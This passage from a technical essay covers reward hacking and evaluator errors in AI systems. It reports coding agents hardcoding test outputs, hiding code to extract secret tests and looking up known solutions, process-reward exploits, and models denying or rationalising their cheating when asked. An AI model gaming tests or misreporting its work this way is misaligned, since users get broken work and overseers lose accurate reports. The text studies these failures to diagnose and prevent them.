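The best setting differs from row to row, and an engineer who doesn't know what is wrong with the verifier wouldn't know which to use. The gains may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers compared several settings on the same tasks. Two of the soft choices beat the perfect verifier's 49.8%. With 600 attempts in each condition, that could be chance, but a real improvement is quite possible because the verifier looks only five steps ahead.

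The second repair changed the weights on safety and progress. For each faulty verifier, the researchers fitted the pair of weights that would have led to the best exact scores on saved decisions, and used soft selection with those weights. This worked well on the hardest tasks near a human hand when the simulated arm responded too strongly. With the original weights and the highest-score rule, safe completion in these tasks had fallen from 82% to 70% as the number of candidates increased from 30 to 75. With the fitted weights and soft selection, it rose from 80% to 86% over the same range.

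The improvement didn't carry over to the full set of tasks. Compared with soft selection under the old weights, the new weights raised safe completion only from 52.3% to 53.9% for the same verifier. For the arm that responded too weakly, they lowered safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% and raised violations from 3.2% to 5.1%. When the verifier misjudged positions, safe completion and violations both rose slightly. The fitted weight on safety was zero in that case, presumably because the predicted violations were too unreliable to be useful, so the robot chose its actions by predicted progress alone.

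## Testing the reward against an independent standard

A perfect evaluator identifies the plans that earn the most reward, but it can't show whether the reward measures the right thing. To test the reward, engineers need a second measure of success that nobody has used to train the planner or choose its plans. They optimize for the reward in stages, more strongly each time, and use the second measure to check a sample of the results at each stage.

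The second measure is a proxy for the intended worth U. As in the search-budget test, if R rises while U falls, there is a reward error. If R stays low, the engineers should first look for an evaluator error or a search error.

A rising R with a level U is harder to interpret. The reward may have stopped favouring better results, or the planner may be unable to produce them. To find out which, the engineers can sample many outputs and select the best according to the second measure. If these are much better than the outputs the reward scores highest, the planner could produce better results and the reward ranked them too low.

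Engineers can optimize harder by training longer on the reward or by raising N in best-of-N. If best-of-N selects outputs using the reward itself, V and R are the same number, so there can be no evaluator error and any fall in U must come from the reward.

The engineers don't need new samples for each N, because one pool of outputs gives the whole curve. Gao and colleagues used an estimator of this kind. Sort T outputs from the lowest reward to the highest. In a random draw of N of them, the output in place k has the highest reward with probability

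C(k − 1, N − 1) / C(T, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. These probabilities are the weights for averaging the outputs' scores on the second measure. Suppose four outputs, in order of reward, score 0, 2, 4 and 1 on the second measure. The expected score is 1.75 for one sample, 2.17 for two, 1.75 for three and 1 for four, so the curve peaks at two samples.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

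To put different amounts of optimization on one scale, researchers usually measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The standard measure is the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀ to the optimized policy π:

KL = Σ π(x) · log(π(x) / π₀(x))

The sum runs over all possible outputs x, and the logarithm is natural. If the two policies are identical, the divergence is 0. If a model used to answer "yes" half the time and now does so 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9·log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

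Best-of-N also changes the distribution of outputs, even though it leaves the model alone. Its divergence is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

which gives 1.4 for N = 10, 3.6 for N = 100 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

KL divergence measures how much a model's outputs have changed, whether or not they have improved. Suppose a model used to open one answer in a thousand with a particular greeting and now opens every answer with it. The divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9, which is larger than the divergence from choosing the best of a thousand answers, yet the model's answers may be no better than before.

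### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how true quality varies as a policy changes. They replaced human judges with a gold model of 6 billion parameters because human judgements were too expensive to collect in bulk. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and they trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to predict its preferences.

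The researchers wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and found that the gain in gold reward followed two simple formulas:

- for best-of-N, d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β how fast the gains wear off. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it held when they tested it in a new experiment with N up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

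The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, it gives these values.

| d | KL divergence | Samples N | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

In this example, a team that draws 22,000 samples does no better than one that draws six, and worse than one that draws 147. The proxy's own score would keep rising all the way down the table, so only the gold score could show the team where to stop. (The last row lies beyond the experiments, which ended at a divergence of about 10.)

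For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), which with the same coefficients gives a d of about 20 and a KL divergence of about 400. The fitted coefficients differ between the two methods, so this comparison is only illustrative, but Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence to get the same effect. Engineers therefore can't use a divergence limit that suits best-of-N to decide when to stop reinforcement learning. The proxy score is a better common scale. The two methods' gold scores looked much more alike when plotted against it, although reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher.

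A common precaution is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the divergence. In these experiments, the penalty had an effect like stopping optimization early and gave no better gold score at a given divergence, though the researchers warned that this result could depend on their settings. Policy size mattered less than they expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

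### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on more comparisons held up better, but they couldn't fit a clean law to the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Under their law, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the limit on KL divergence.

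They prove an upper limit for a simplified model in which the gold rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the fraction of all responses that are possible answers to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM could answer the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other response, so the most the policy can do is pick the best of those 2pM. The best of n normal draws averages at most about σ√(2 log n). The divergence limit restricts the policy similarly, because a divergence of K allows about as much improvement as choosing the best of e^K responses.

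So if K is well below log(pM), the policy misses some of the available gain. If K is well above it, there is no more information for the extra optimization to use. The next table sets K = log(pM) and uses the invented values p = 0.01 and σ = 1.

| Comparisons M | Divergence limit K | Equivalent N | Upper limit on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1.8 | 15 | 1.9 |
| 30,000 | 5.7 | 810 | 3.4 |
| 300,000 | 8.0 | 8,200 | 4.0 |

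With 500 times as much data, a team can usefully draw about 500 times as many samples, but its maximum gain only doubles.

A team can use this rule to work out how far to move the stopping point as the data grows, but not to locate it, because nobody can measure p directly and the theory leaves constant factors open. The team would still have to find the peak once with an independent measure. After that, ten times as many comparisons would justify raising K by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten. The theorem also predicts a plateau where Gao and colleagues measured a fall. It assumes a proxy that makes the best possible use of the comparisons, and with such a proxy, further optimization neither helps nor hurts. Real proxies make worse use of the comparisons, so optimizing past the peak can do more harm than the theorem predicts.

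In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores. Proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The researchers drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded each proxy's highest gold gain at any N. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

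A curve based on log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the smallest proxy's results don't distinguish the two curves. When the researchers made the comparisons noisy, which changed about a third of the labels, plain log M fitted that proxy's results slightly better. For the two larger proxies, the square-root curve fitted better when the labels were clean. On either curve, gains grow very slowly with data. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N and a method that reweights sampled responses to imitate reinforcement learning. They haven't yet tested the law with human judges or by training a policy.

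### Training on process reward models alone

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models in their other role, as rewards for training. They trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, using the process reward model's score as the only reward. The independent standard was the answer key, which was not used in training.

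With the Skywork process reward model, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With the Qwen process reward model, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. Both models were faulty as rewards, because the reward rose without accuracy improving.

Qwen and Skywork failed in different ways because they score solutions differently. Qwen identifies the first wrong step, and the researchers gave each solution the score of its lowest-scoring step. The policy trained with Qwen learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which received a full score because it contains no errors. Skywork estimates the chance of eventual success, and the researchers used its score for the last step. The policy trained with Skywork learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions.

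To find out how much of Skywork's reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had another language model reword the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, the average score was 0.246 for the original policy, 0.641 for the trained policy and 0.472 for the trained policy's reworded solutions. Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The remaining 57% isn't evidence of better reasoning, because the policy still got almost every answer wrong in training.

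The experiment would have been more informative with a stronger policy. A model this small can solve very few AIME problems, so its accuracy might have stayed near zero even with a good reward. The result shows that a policy can earn these rewards without solving problems, but not how much accuracy a capable model would lose by training on them.

Tiwari and colleagues also ran two easier tests. In one, they edited existing solutions. Rewording barely changed the scores, while false assumptions lowered them by an average of 0.78 with Qwen but only 0.15 with Skywork. In the other, they searched for 100-token strings that raise the score of a wrong solution. On new problems, the best string raised the smaller Skywork model's average score from 0.305 to 0.924. A larger Skywork model's scores barely changed, and Qwen's fell slightly.

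Neither test would have predicted what happened in training. Qwen resisted the strings but later gave full marks to an empty introduction. Style seemed to have almost no effect on either model's scores when the researchers reworded ordinary solutions, yet it accounted for much of what the policy gained from Skywork. A reward can be accurate on the outputs a policy produces now and badly wrong on those it will produce after training, so engineers have to test the reward by optimizing a policy against it.

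### Coding models that pass tests without doing the task

Developers often train coding models on problems with automatic tests and reward the model when its program passes. In this case, R is whether the program passes the tests, and U is whether it does what the user asked for.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent standard for this case, with two sets of tests for each of 30 programming tasks. Agents can run the visible tests as often as they like, and each of these tests checks one feature. The hidden tests check the same features in combination. For a database, for example, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test checks both in one query. The written specification already requires these combinations, and a reference program passes both sets, so the hidden tests add no new requirements.

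Every model scored close to full marks on the visible tests but often scored far lower on the hidden ones. Anthropic's Claude Code scored roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones with each of three search strategies. One agent that was asked to write a compiler produced 2,900 lines of code that looked up the test inputs in a table and returned memorized outputs. Further search didn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores, and in several settings the gap widened. It also tended to be larger for longer programs and weaker models.

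Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, meaning that the agent earns the reward without doing what the designers wanted. Some of it may be ordinary bugs. Suppose every feature passes its visible test but has a 10% chance of a fault that appears only when features are combined. A hidden test that uses three features then passes 73% of the time, which leaves a gap of 27 points even if the agent tried to write a correct program. The visible tests are still a faulty reward in that case, because they give a broken program full marks, but we can't tell from the gap alone whether the agent knew the program was broken.

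ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems, removes this ambiguity. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that one expected value in the visible tests is wrong, so every correct solution fails a test. A model can pass them all only by writing a wrong program or interfering with the tests, so it can't pass by accident. The instructions in the paper's version forbid special treatment of test inputs and invite the model to stop and explain if it can't complete the task as specified.

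Cheating can greatly distort the results of ordinary evaluations. The evaluation organization METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret set of tests. In another, it found hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

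METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours when it counted as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The model and its runs were the same in all three calculations, so the spread comes entirely from the choice of standard.

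Other reviews have found similar behaviour. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that on hard problems, leading coding models tend to obtain the answer rather than work it out. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) describes an audit by the software company Cursor of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a standard coding benchmark. Cursor judged that the model had looked up a known solution in 63% of its successful runs. Rogero also finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often.

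### Asking the model whether it did what the user wanted

After a model cheats, engineers can ask it whether what it did matched the user's intent. If it answers no, it apparently understood the task, and a better understanding wouldn't have prevented the cheating. If its program also passed the tests, the model judged the task correctly and the reward was wrong.

The answer is useful only together with the test result. If the tests passed a program that the user would reject, there is a reward error regardless of the model's answer. If the tests rejected the program, the cheating was not rewarded this time. The model may have mispredicted the result of these tests, or it may have learned to cheat from an earlier reward that favored cheating.

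Experiments suggest that models often recognize when they are cheating. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined runs in which agents cheated when a test contradicted the specification. In 34% of these runs, the agent described its actions as a hack, hardcoding or cheating. In 35%, it wondered whether anyone checking the work would catch it. Some models were much more open than others with the user about the cheating afterwards. Two Claude models never cheated in 240 runs and reported the contradictory test to the user in 238 of them.

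Asking a model directly is less reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) monitored models in cybersecurity tests with clear rules about what was allowed, and every model it examined attempted to cheat in some runs. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the models didn't consistently admit this when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged the action, they often said the rules allowed it. AISI thinks some may have misunderstood the rules.

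A model's denial that it cheated is weak evidence, because the model may have misjudged the user's intent, or judged it correctly and misreported. An admission is stronger evidence, but the model may simply be agreeing with the question's suggestion that it cheated. The engineers can check for this by asking the same question about honest solutions and counting the false confessions.

The timing of the question also matters, because a model's view of its own conduct can change during a task. *Why do models task game* describes a run in which DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a web page draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds. Early on, the model wrote in its reasoning that the charts should keep their appearance, and it twice undid changes that altered how they looked. It also noticed that the automatic checks wouldn't detect such changes. After many failed attempts, it accepted a version that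 took 143 milliseconds but matched only 7.7% of the original output. It reasoned that the instructions didn't explicitly forbid the change and that the result might count as a feature, then marked the work as ready.

The model would probably have called this a violation if asked at the start, but might have defended it by the end. This happened in only 2 of 77 runs, but the same investigation found that DeepSeek v4 Pro regularly used convenient rough calculations to convince itself that it had succeeded. A sincere but mistaken "yes" at the end of a task can therefore hide a correct judgement at the start.

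Researchers can change what a model believes about its reward and observe what it does, instead of relying on its answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to be honest.

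| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 points to 78, so the later version's behavior depended much more on what it believed the grader would reward. If such a model predicts its reward correctly, better predictions can only make it follow a faulty reward more closely, so the engineers have to fix the reward.

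A small gap in this test wouldn't rule out a problem with the model. Højmark and colleagues found cases in which a model identified the set-up as a test and sided with the user because it predicted that the graders would reward that.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early method for training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken shortcuts. More honest reports would help with diagnosis, but they wouldn't necessarily reduce cheating. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. When it asked agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it, they cheated in 56.3% of runs, compared with 55.6% without the request.

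### When the standard shares the reward's errors

The main weakness of testing the reward against an independent standard is that the standard is often another model, which may make the same mistakes as the reward. For example, both may favour confident writing because they learned from similar text or from the same people's judgements.

An extension of the earlier selection example shows the effect. Let an output's true quality be q. The reward is q + c + e and the gold score is q + c + h, where c is an error they share, and e and h are separate errors. If q, c, e and h are independent standard normal variables, choosing outputs by reward gives these averages.

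| Candidates | Reward of the winner | Gold score of the winner | True quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.35 | 2.90 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 5.61 | 3.74 | 1.87 |

The gold score correctly shows that the reward is inflated, but the gain it measures is still twice the real one. If the shared error is heavy-tailed, the gold score can keep rising with the reward while true quality falls back to the average, so the reward passes the test.

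The overoptimization laws can't detect errors of this kind. In both sets of experiments, the researchers trained the proxy on the gold model's labels and treated the gold score as the truth. The results describe only how a proxy departs from its gold model, so they don't show how the gold model differs from human judgment.

Using several models as judges helps only somewhat. The main judges in *BAITBENCH* came from the same families as some of the agents they judged, so the researchers checked for favouritism by having a model from an unrelated family judge all 1,258 runs again. It labelled 59.5% of them as cheating, close to the original 57.1%, and agreed with the two main judges on 96.4% and 93.5% of runs. This is good evidence against favouritism, but all three models could overlook the same subtle form of cheating and still agree this often.

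A standard that works differently from the reward is safer. Fluent writing doesn't affect whether an answer matches an answer key, and the comments describing a program don't affect whether it passes a hidden test. But these standards are narrow. An answer key doesn't show whether the reasoning was valid, and hidden tests cover only the situations someone thought to include.

Human experts can look for faults that nobody anticipated, although persuasive outputs can mislead them too. Expert review is slow and expensive, so it makes sense to review samples from a few widely separated stages of optimization. If experts approve 60% of the outputs at one stage and 50% at a later one, a team needs nearly 400 outputs from each stage to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. The team should also set aside a fresh sample for the final check, because once it uses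 the experts' scores to choose where to stop, it has begun to optimize those scores too, and the score at the chosen point will be slightly too high.

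## Finding the evaluator when it is not a separate component

Most of the tests so far need the evaluator's score for an option, and some need an evaluator that engineers can take out and replace. But training can also produce a network that plans without any part its designers built as an evaluator. The network takes in a position and outputs a move, and any comparison of options happens among its internal numbers. Engineers have to find the evaluator before they can test it, which takes three steps:

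1. Find internal activity that predicts what the network will do several moves later.
2. Change that activity and check that the behaviour changes to match.
3. Work out which options the activity favours, and compare that preference with the training reward.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues carried out the first two steps on a network that plays a box-pushing puzzle. They trained probes, simple models that each read one fact from the network's internal numbers, and then edited those numbers to change what each probe read.

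| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (F1, out of 100) | Edits that changed the action as intended | Same, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the player will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best case counts an edit as successful if it worked for any of the three alternative directions without pushing a box into an obvious dead end. Even by this measure, edits based on three of the four probes had little effect. The next-box probe predicted fairly well, but editing the activity it read hardly changed the play, so that activity probably accompanies the plan without controlling it. An engineer who stopped after the first step could easily test the wrong numbers.

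### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, which can make the level unsolvable. Training levels have four boxes on a 10×10 grid. The reward is +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every step. Finishing in 40 steps without pushing a box off a target therefore earns 4 + 10 − 4 = 10, before discounting.

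The network, DRC(3,3), uses a design Arthur Guez and others introduced in 2019. It learned by trial and error over two billion steps, without a search program or a copy of the rules. It has three layers, and each layer stores 32 grids of numbers called channels, with one number for each square of the board. Before each move, the network runs through all its layers three times. Each run of a layer updates a square mainly from the squares next to it, so information spreads about one square at a time. The network keeps its channels from one move to the next, so a plan can persist while the player carries it out. A final stage turns the last layer's channels into a choice of move and an estimate of future reward.

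The search-budget test had already suggested that this network plans, since it solved 4.7% more levels when given six extra rounds of computation before the first move. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the player often walks in circles early in a level, and that the plan their probe read from the network changed 60% faster during these loops. But they could not find a number in the network that represented each plan's value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value.

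### Where the network stores its plan

A later study by several of the same researchers, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found the plan without probes. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that 59, which they call path channels, hold planned moves. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means the player will push a box right from that square. Twenty path channels describe the movements of boxes, ten describe the movements of the player, and 29 combine several directions. The other 37 channels hold the next move, the positions of objects, or activity that the researchers couldn't interpret.

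Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves ten to fifty steps ahead. The network needs both because two boxes may cross the same square in different directions at different times. The long-term channel holds the later push until the player has made the earlier one.

To check these labels, the researchers erased what a set of channels had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute those channels from the latest observation. This removes long-term information but leaves whatever the network can work out immediately. On medium-difficulty levels, the solve rate fell by 57.6% when they did this to the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37. Part of that difference could come from the number of channels, so they also tested a random 37 of the path channels, and the solve rate fell by 41.3%. The path channels carry most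 of the long-term plan, though the 10.5% drop suggests that the others carry a little of it or help in some other way.

They then edited channels at 10,000 moments of play to make the player take a different action.

| What the researchers edited | Edits that produced the new action |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass the next move to the final stage | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next move on the player's square | 98.9% |
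| Box and player path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Player path channels | 53.2% |
| Earlier probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Earlier probe for player movement | 20.7% |

The highest scores are the least informative about planning, because those channels come just before the output and changing them is much like changing the chosen move. The 86.3% for the box channels is better evidence, because these channels describe where boxes will go and the network still has to compute the player's moves. The player channels scored lower partly because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was.

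### How paths grow, die and compete

A kernel is a small grid of learned weights that determines how a square's neighbours affect it. Because the path channels have a clear meaning, Taufeeque and colleagues could read much of the planning method directly from the kernels that connect those channels.

1. **Starting.** One set of kernels detects boxes and targets in the image and activates a few path squares next to them.
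2. **Extending.** Other kernels lengthen these paths by a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The kernels that continue straight ahead are stronger than those that turn.
3. **Pruning.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. The extension kernels carry it back along a path that has run into one, which weakens the path and lets an alternative grow.
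4. **Choosing.** When a box has several possible directions, the short-term channels for those directions suppress each other until one remains.

Some invented numbers show how the last step lets a small lead decide between two directions. Suppose "down" has an activity of 0.50 on the box's square and "right" has 0.48. Each round multiplies a channel's activity by 1.8 and then subtracts 0.8 times the other channel's previous activity. The values are 0.52 and 0.46 after one round, 0.56 and 0.42 after two, 0.67 and 0.31 after three, and 0.95 and 0.03 after four.

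The researchers tested the pruning on a 20×20 level. The network extended a path backwards from the target, passed a junction, turned at a wall and ran into another wall. Negative activity then spread back towards the junction, and a different turn replaced the first and reached the box. When the researchers forced the activity at the wall to be positive, the failing path remained, and the network planned to push the box through the wall. They repeated this at similar moments in 512 levels. The change preserved the failing path in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones, where negative activity also affects the competition between directions.

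They tested the competition on a level with two equally good paths. When they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both paths stayed active. Four other networks, trained independently, developed the same kinds of path channel and extension kernel, and most showed the same pattern of competition.

Knowing the mechanism can also reveal which fault caused a failure, which the network's play alone would not show. The network solves the 20×20 level but fails on larger versions of it, because the activity fades as a path gets longer and the two ends never meet. This is a search error, since the network can't choose the right path if it never completes it. Multiplying the weights that maintain and update the channels by 1.2 let the network solve versions of up to 40×40. A factor of 1.4 could make the activity chaotic and leave the planner stuck on a wrong path.

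### An evaluator that ignores the length of a path

Locating the plan allowed Taufeeque and colleagues to compare how the network ranks paths with how the reward ranks them. The strength of activity in the path channels determines which path survives, so it acts as the network's evaluator. Because the reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, an accurate forecast of the return would score a long path below a short one. The researchers found that the activity does not encode path length at all.

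The network still usually takes the short path because paths grow one square at a time, so a short one generally connects the box to the target first. Its activity then suppresses the other paths before they are complete.

The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. They built a level with a left path of 13 squares and a right path of 7, and loaded both into the network's memory with two squares missing from each. Both paths reached the target, but the left one arrived with stronger activity and eliminated the right one. When the left path had three squares missing and the right path had two, the network chose the right path. The outcome therefore depended on how much of each path the network still had to find, not on the path's total length.

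In the terms of the reference-plan test, the long path is A and the short path is B. The evaluator made an error by scoring A above B, since B would have earned about 0.6 more reward by using six fewer pushes. The evidence comes from one hand-built level and a starting memory that the network would be unlikely to reach by itself, so it shows what the evaluator leaves out but not much about how often the omission matters. The omission might matter in ordinary play when a long route is straight and a short one has many turns, because the straight kernels are stronger.

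It seems better to record such a harmless mismatch as an error and to note what keeps it harmless, though the choice of term is partly a matter of words. The mismatch makes almost no difference to the player's results on ordinary levels, because the order of the search supplies the penalty on long paths that the evaluator lacks. If an engineer sped up the network so that every path connected in a single round, that would normally count as an improvement to the search, but it would remove the only thing that favours short paths. Exact search did similar damage to the translation programs described earlier, whose scoring worked tolerably only alongside a weak search.

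The example also doesn't fit the definition of an evaluator well. Shannon's formula gives a chess position the same score no matter how the program reached it. This network chose the same 13-square path in one contest and rejected it in the other, so the path has no score independent of the search history. An engineer can still compare the activity of two paths when the network chooses between them, but should repeat the comparison from several starting points before concluding which one the network tends to choose.

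The network also has a separate value output, which estimates future reward. This output helps adjust the policy during training but isn't used to choose moves during play. Taufeeque and colleagues think the network probably computes it by counting the active squares in the path channels. If they are right, the estimate tracks plan length and would correctly rate the 13-square plan below the 7-square plan, even though the path channels selected the 13-square plan. A team that checked only the part labelled "value" would find an accurate estimate and wrongly conclude that the evaluator had made no error.

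### Whether the network is a mesa-optimizer

A mesa-optimizer is a learned system that itself optimizes. Evan Hubinger and others introduced the term in 2019, when nobody had a clear example, and asked whether such a system might pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the Sokoban network is proof that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. They cite its planning process and its learned value function, which differs from the training reward.

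The first half of the argument is strong. The network builds several possible paths, drops those that hit obstacles, and picks one. Editing the relevant numbers changes which path it picks. These findings also answer much of the doubt in the 2024 study, which found no evidence of competing plans held at the same time.

The evidence that the planner selects plans by value is weaker. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. The path channels register whether a path reaches a target or hits a wall, which is a prediction about its outcome. But among the paths that work, the planner mostly selects the one that connected first. The experiments fit either a value function that omits the penalty for each step or a race between paths that tends to give good results, with no representation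 of the goal apart from the race itself.

The network is a mesa-optimizer if the term covers any learned process that compares alternatives and selects one by an internal measure, but this is unproven if the term requires an objective that the network represents separately from its search. The analysis doesn't explain 21 channels or how the network decides to switch from one box to another, and a small, apparently irrelevant change to an obstacle sometimes changes the plan. None of this affects the diagnosis, which depends only on the ranking of the options. The missing step cost isn't evidence that the network has a goal of its own in any worrying sense. Goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in new circumstances, is a separate matter.

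### Signals of success inside language models

Nobody has mapped planning in a large language model in this detail, but researchers have looked for activity that tracks how well an answer is going. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) reports two kinds of neuron, where a neuron is one number in the list that a layer passes to the next. "Value neurons" predict whether the model will end up with a correct answer. "Dopamine neurons", named by analogy with the brain, predict how much the latest paragraph has changed the chance of a correct answer.

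The researchers found the value neurons by training a probe to predict success from all the numbers in a layer, then removing the inputs with the smallest weights. The probe predicted about as well with fewer than 1% of the inputs left. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance. Before the model had written anything, the value neurons' AUC averaged 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. Asking the models how confident they were gave an AUC of 0.52.

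Question length alone gave an AUC of 0.62, and for the smallest model it beat the value neurons on both benchmarks. Some of the early signal may therefore be a rough estimate of the question's difficulty, which doesn't help choose between two ways of answering it. The 0.67 may also be slightly high, since the researchers used the best-performing number of neurons in each case. At the end of the answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

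To see whether the neurons matter, Xu and colleagues set 1% of the numbers in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model to zero and gave the model MATH500, a set of competition problems. The table averages the results for four layers, each tested separately.

| Numbers set to zero | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| A random 1% | 74.6% |
| Those most useful for predicting the next word | 76.4% |
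| Those with the largest weights | 71.6% |
| Those chosen by Wanda, a standard pruning method | 65.8% |

Zeroing the value neurons in one layer hurt some tasks much more than others. Accuracy fell by 38 points on MATH500, 40 on grade-school problems and 16 on science questions. It rose by 3.6 points on one test of factual recall and fell by 3.0 on another.

These results show that the model needs the neurons for reasoning, but not that it uses them to evaluate anything. Length could also explain the contrast with factual recall, because solutions to mathematics problems are much longer than factual answers. Suppose the damage gives every word a 0.2% chance of an error that ruins the answer. A 300-word solution then avoids such an error 55% of the time, and a five-word answer 99% of the time. One of the control experiments is consistent with this explanation. It zeroed a set of numbers that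 are known to distort comparisons between hidden states but have no special link to reward. Scores fell by 9 points on MATH500 and 11 on the grade-school problems, but only 2 on the science questions.

Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They note that probes trained on different samples of answers might select different neurons, and that the selected neurons overlap with unusually large numbers. They have tested no model above 32 billion parameters. They say the most helpful next experiment would be to steer the neurons and measure the effect on performance. The Sokoban edits were convincing because the researchers could choose a direction and make the player go that way. The equivalent here would be to raise the value signal for one of two next steps and see whether the model takes that step more often.

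The dopamine neurons come closer to acting as an evaluator. A second probe learns to predict how much a paragraph changes the chance of success. For example, if 3 of 10 trial completions succeed before the paragraph and 8 of 10 succeed after it, the change is 0.5. The probe's predictions were only weakly related to the measured changes, with an average correlation of 0.28 across layers in one model, even though the researchers kept only paragraphs that changed the chance by more than 0.3. They also used the probe to guide a search, in which the model wrote four candidates for each paragraph and the probe picked one. Average accuracy on MATH500 over three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the pick was random and 67.3% when the model rated the candidates itself. The researchers used the layer that worked best, so the gain may be a little inflated.

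In that experiment, an outside program reads the probe's output and makes the choice, so the probe serves as an evaluator and engineers can test it by substitution like any other verifier. It is unknown whether the model uses the same numbers when it writes without help.

### A model's judgement of its own work

Some evaluators inside a language model need no locating, because engineers can simply ask. A model that works as an agent judges its own drafts when it decides which to keep, whether to revise and when to stop. To test that judgement, engineers can show it pairs of outputs whose quality they already know. (Asking a model whether it has gamed a test is a different use of such questions, since it concerns the reward.)

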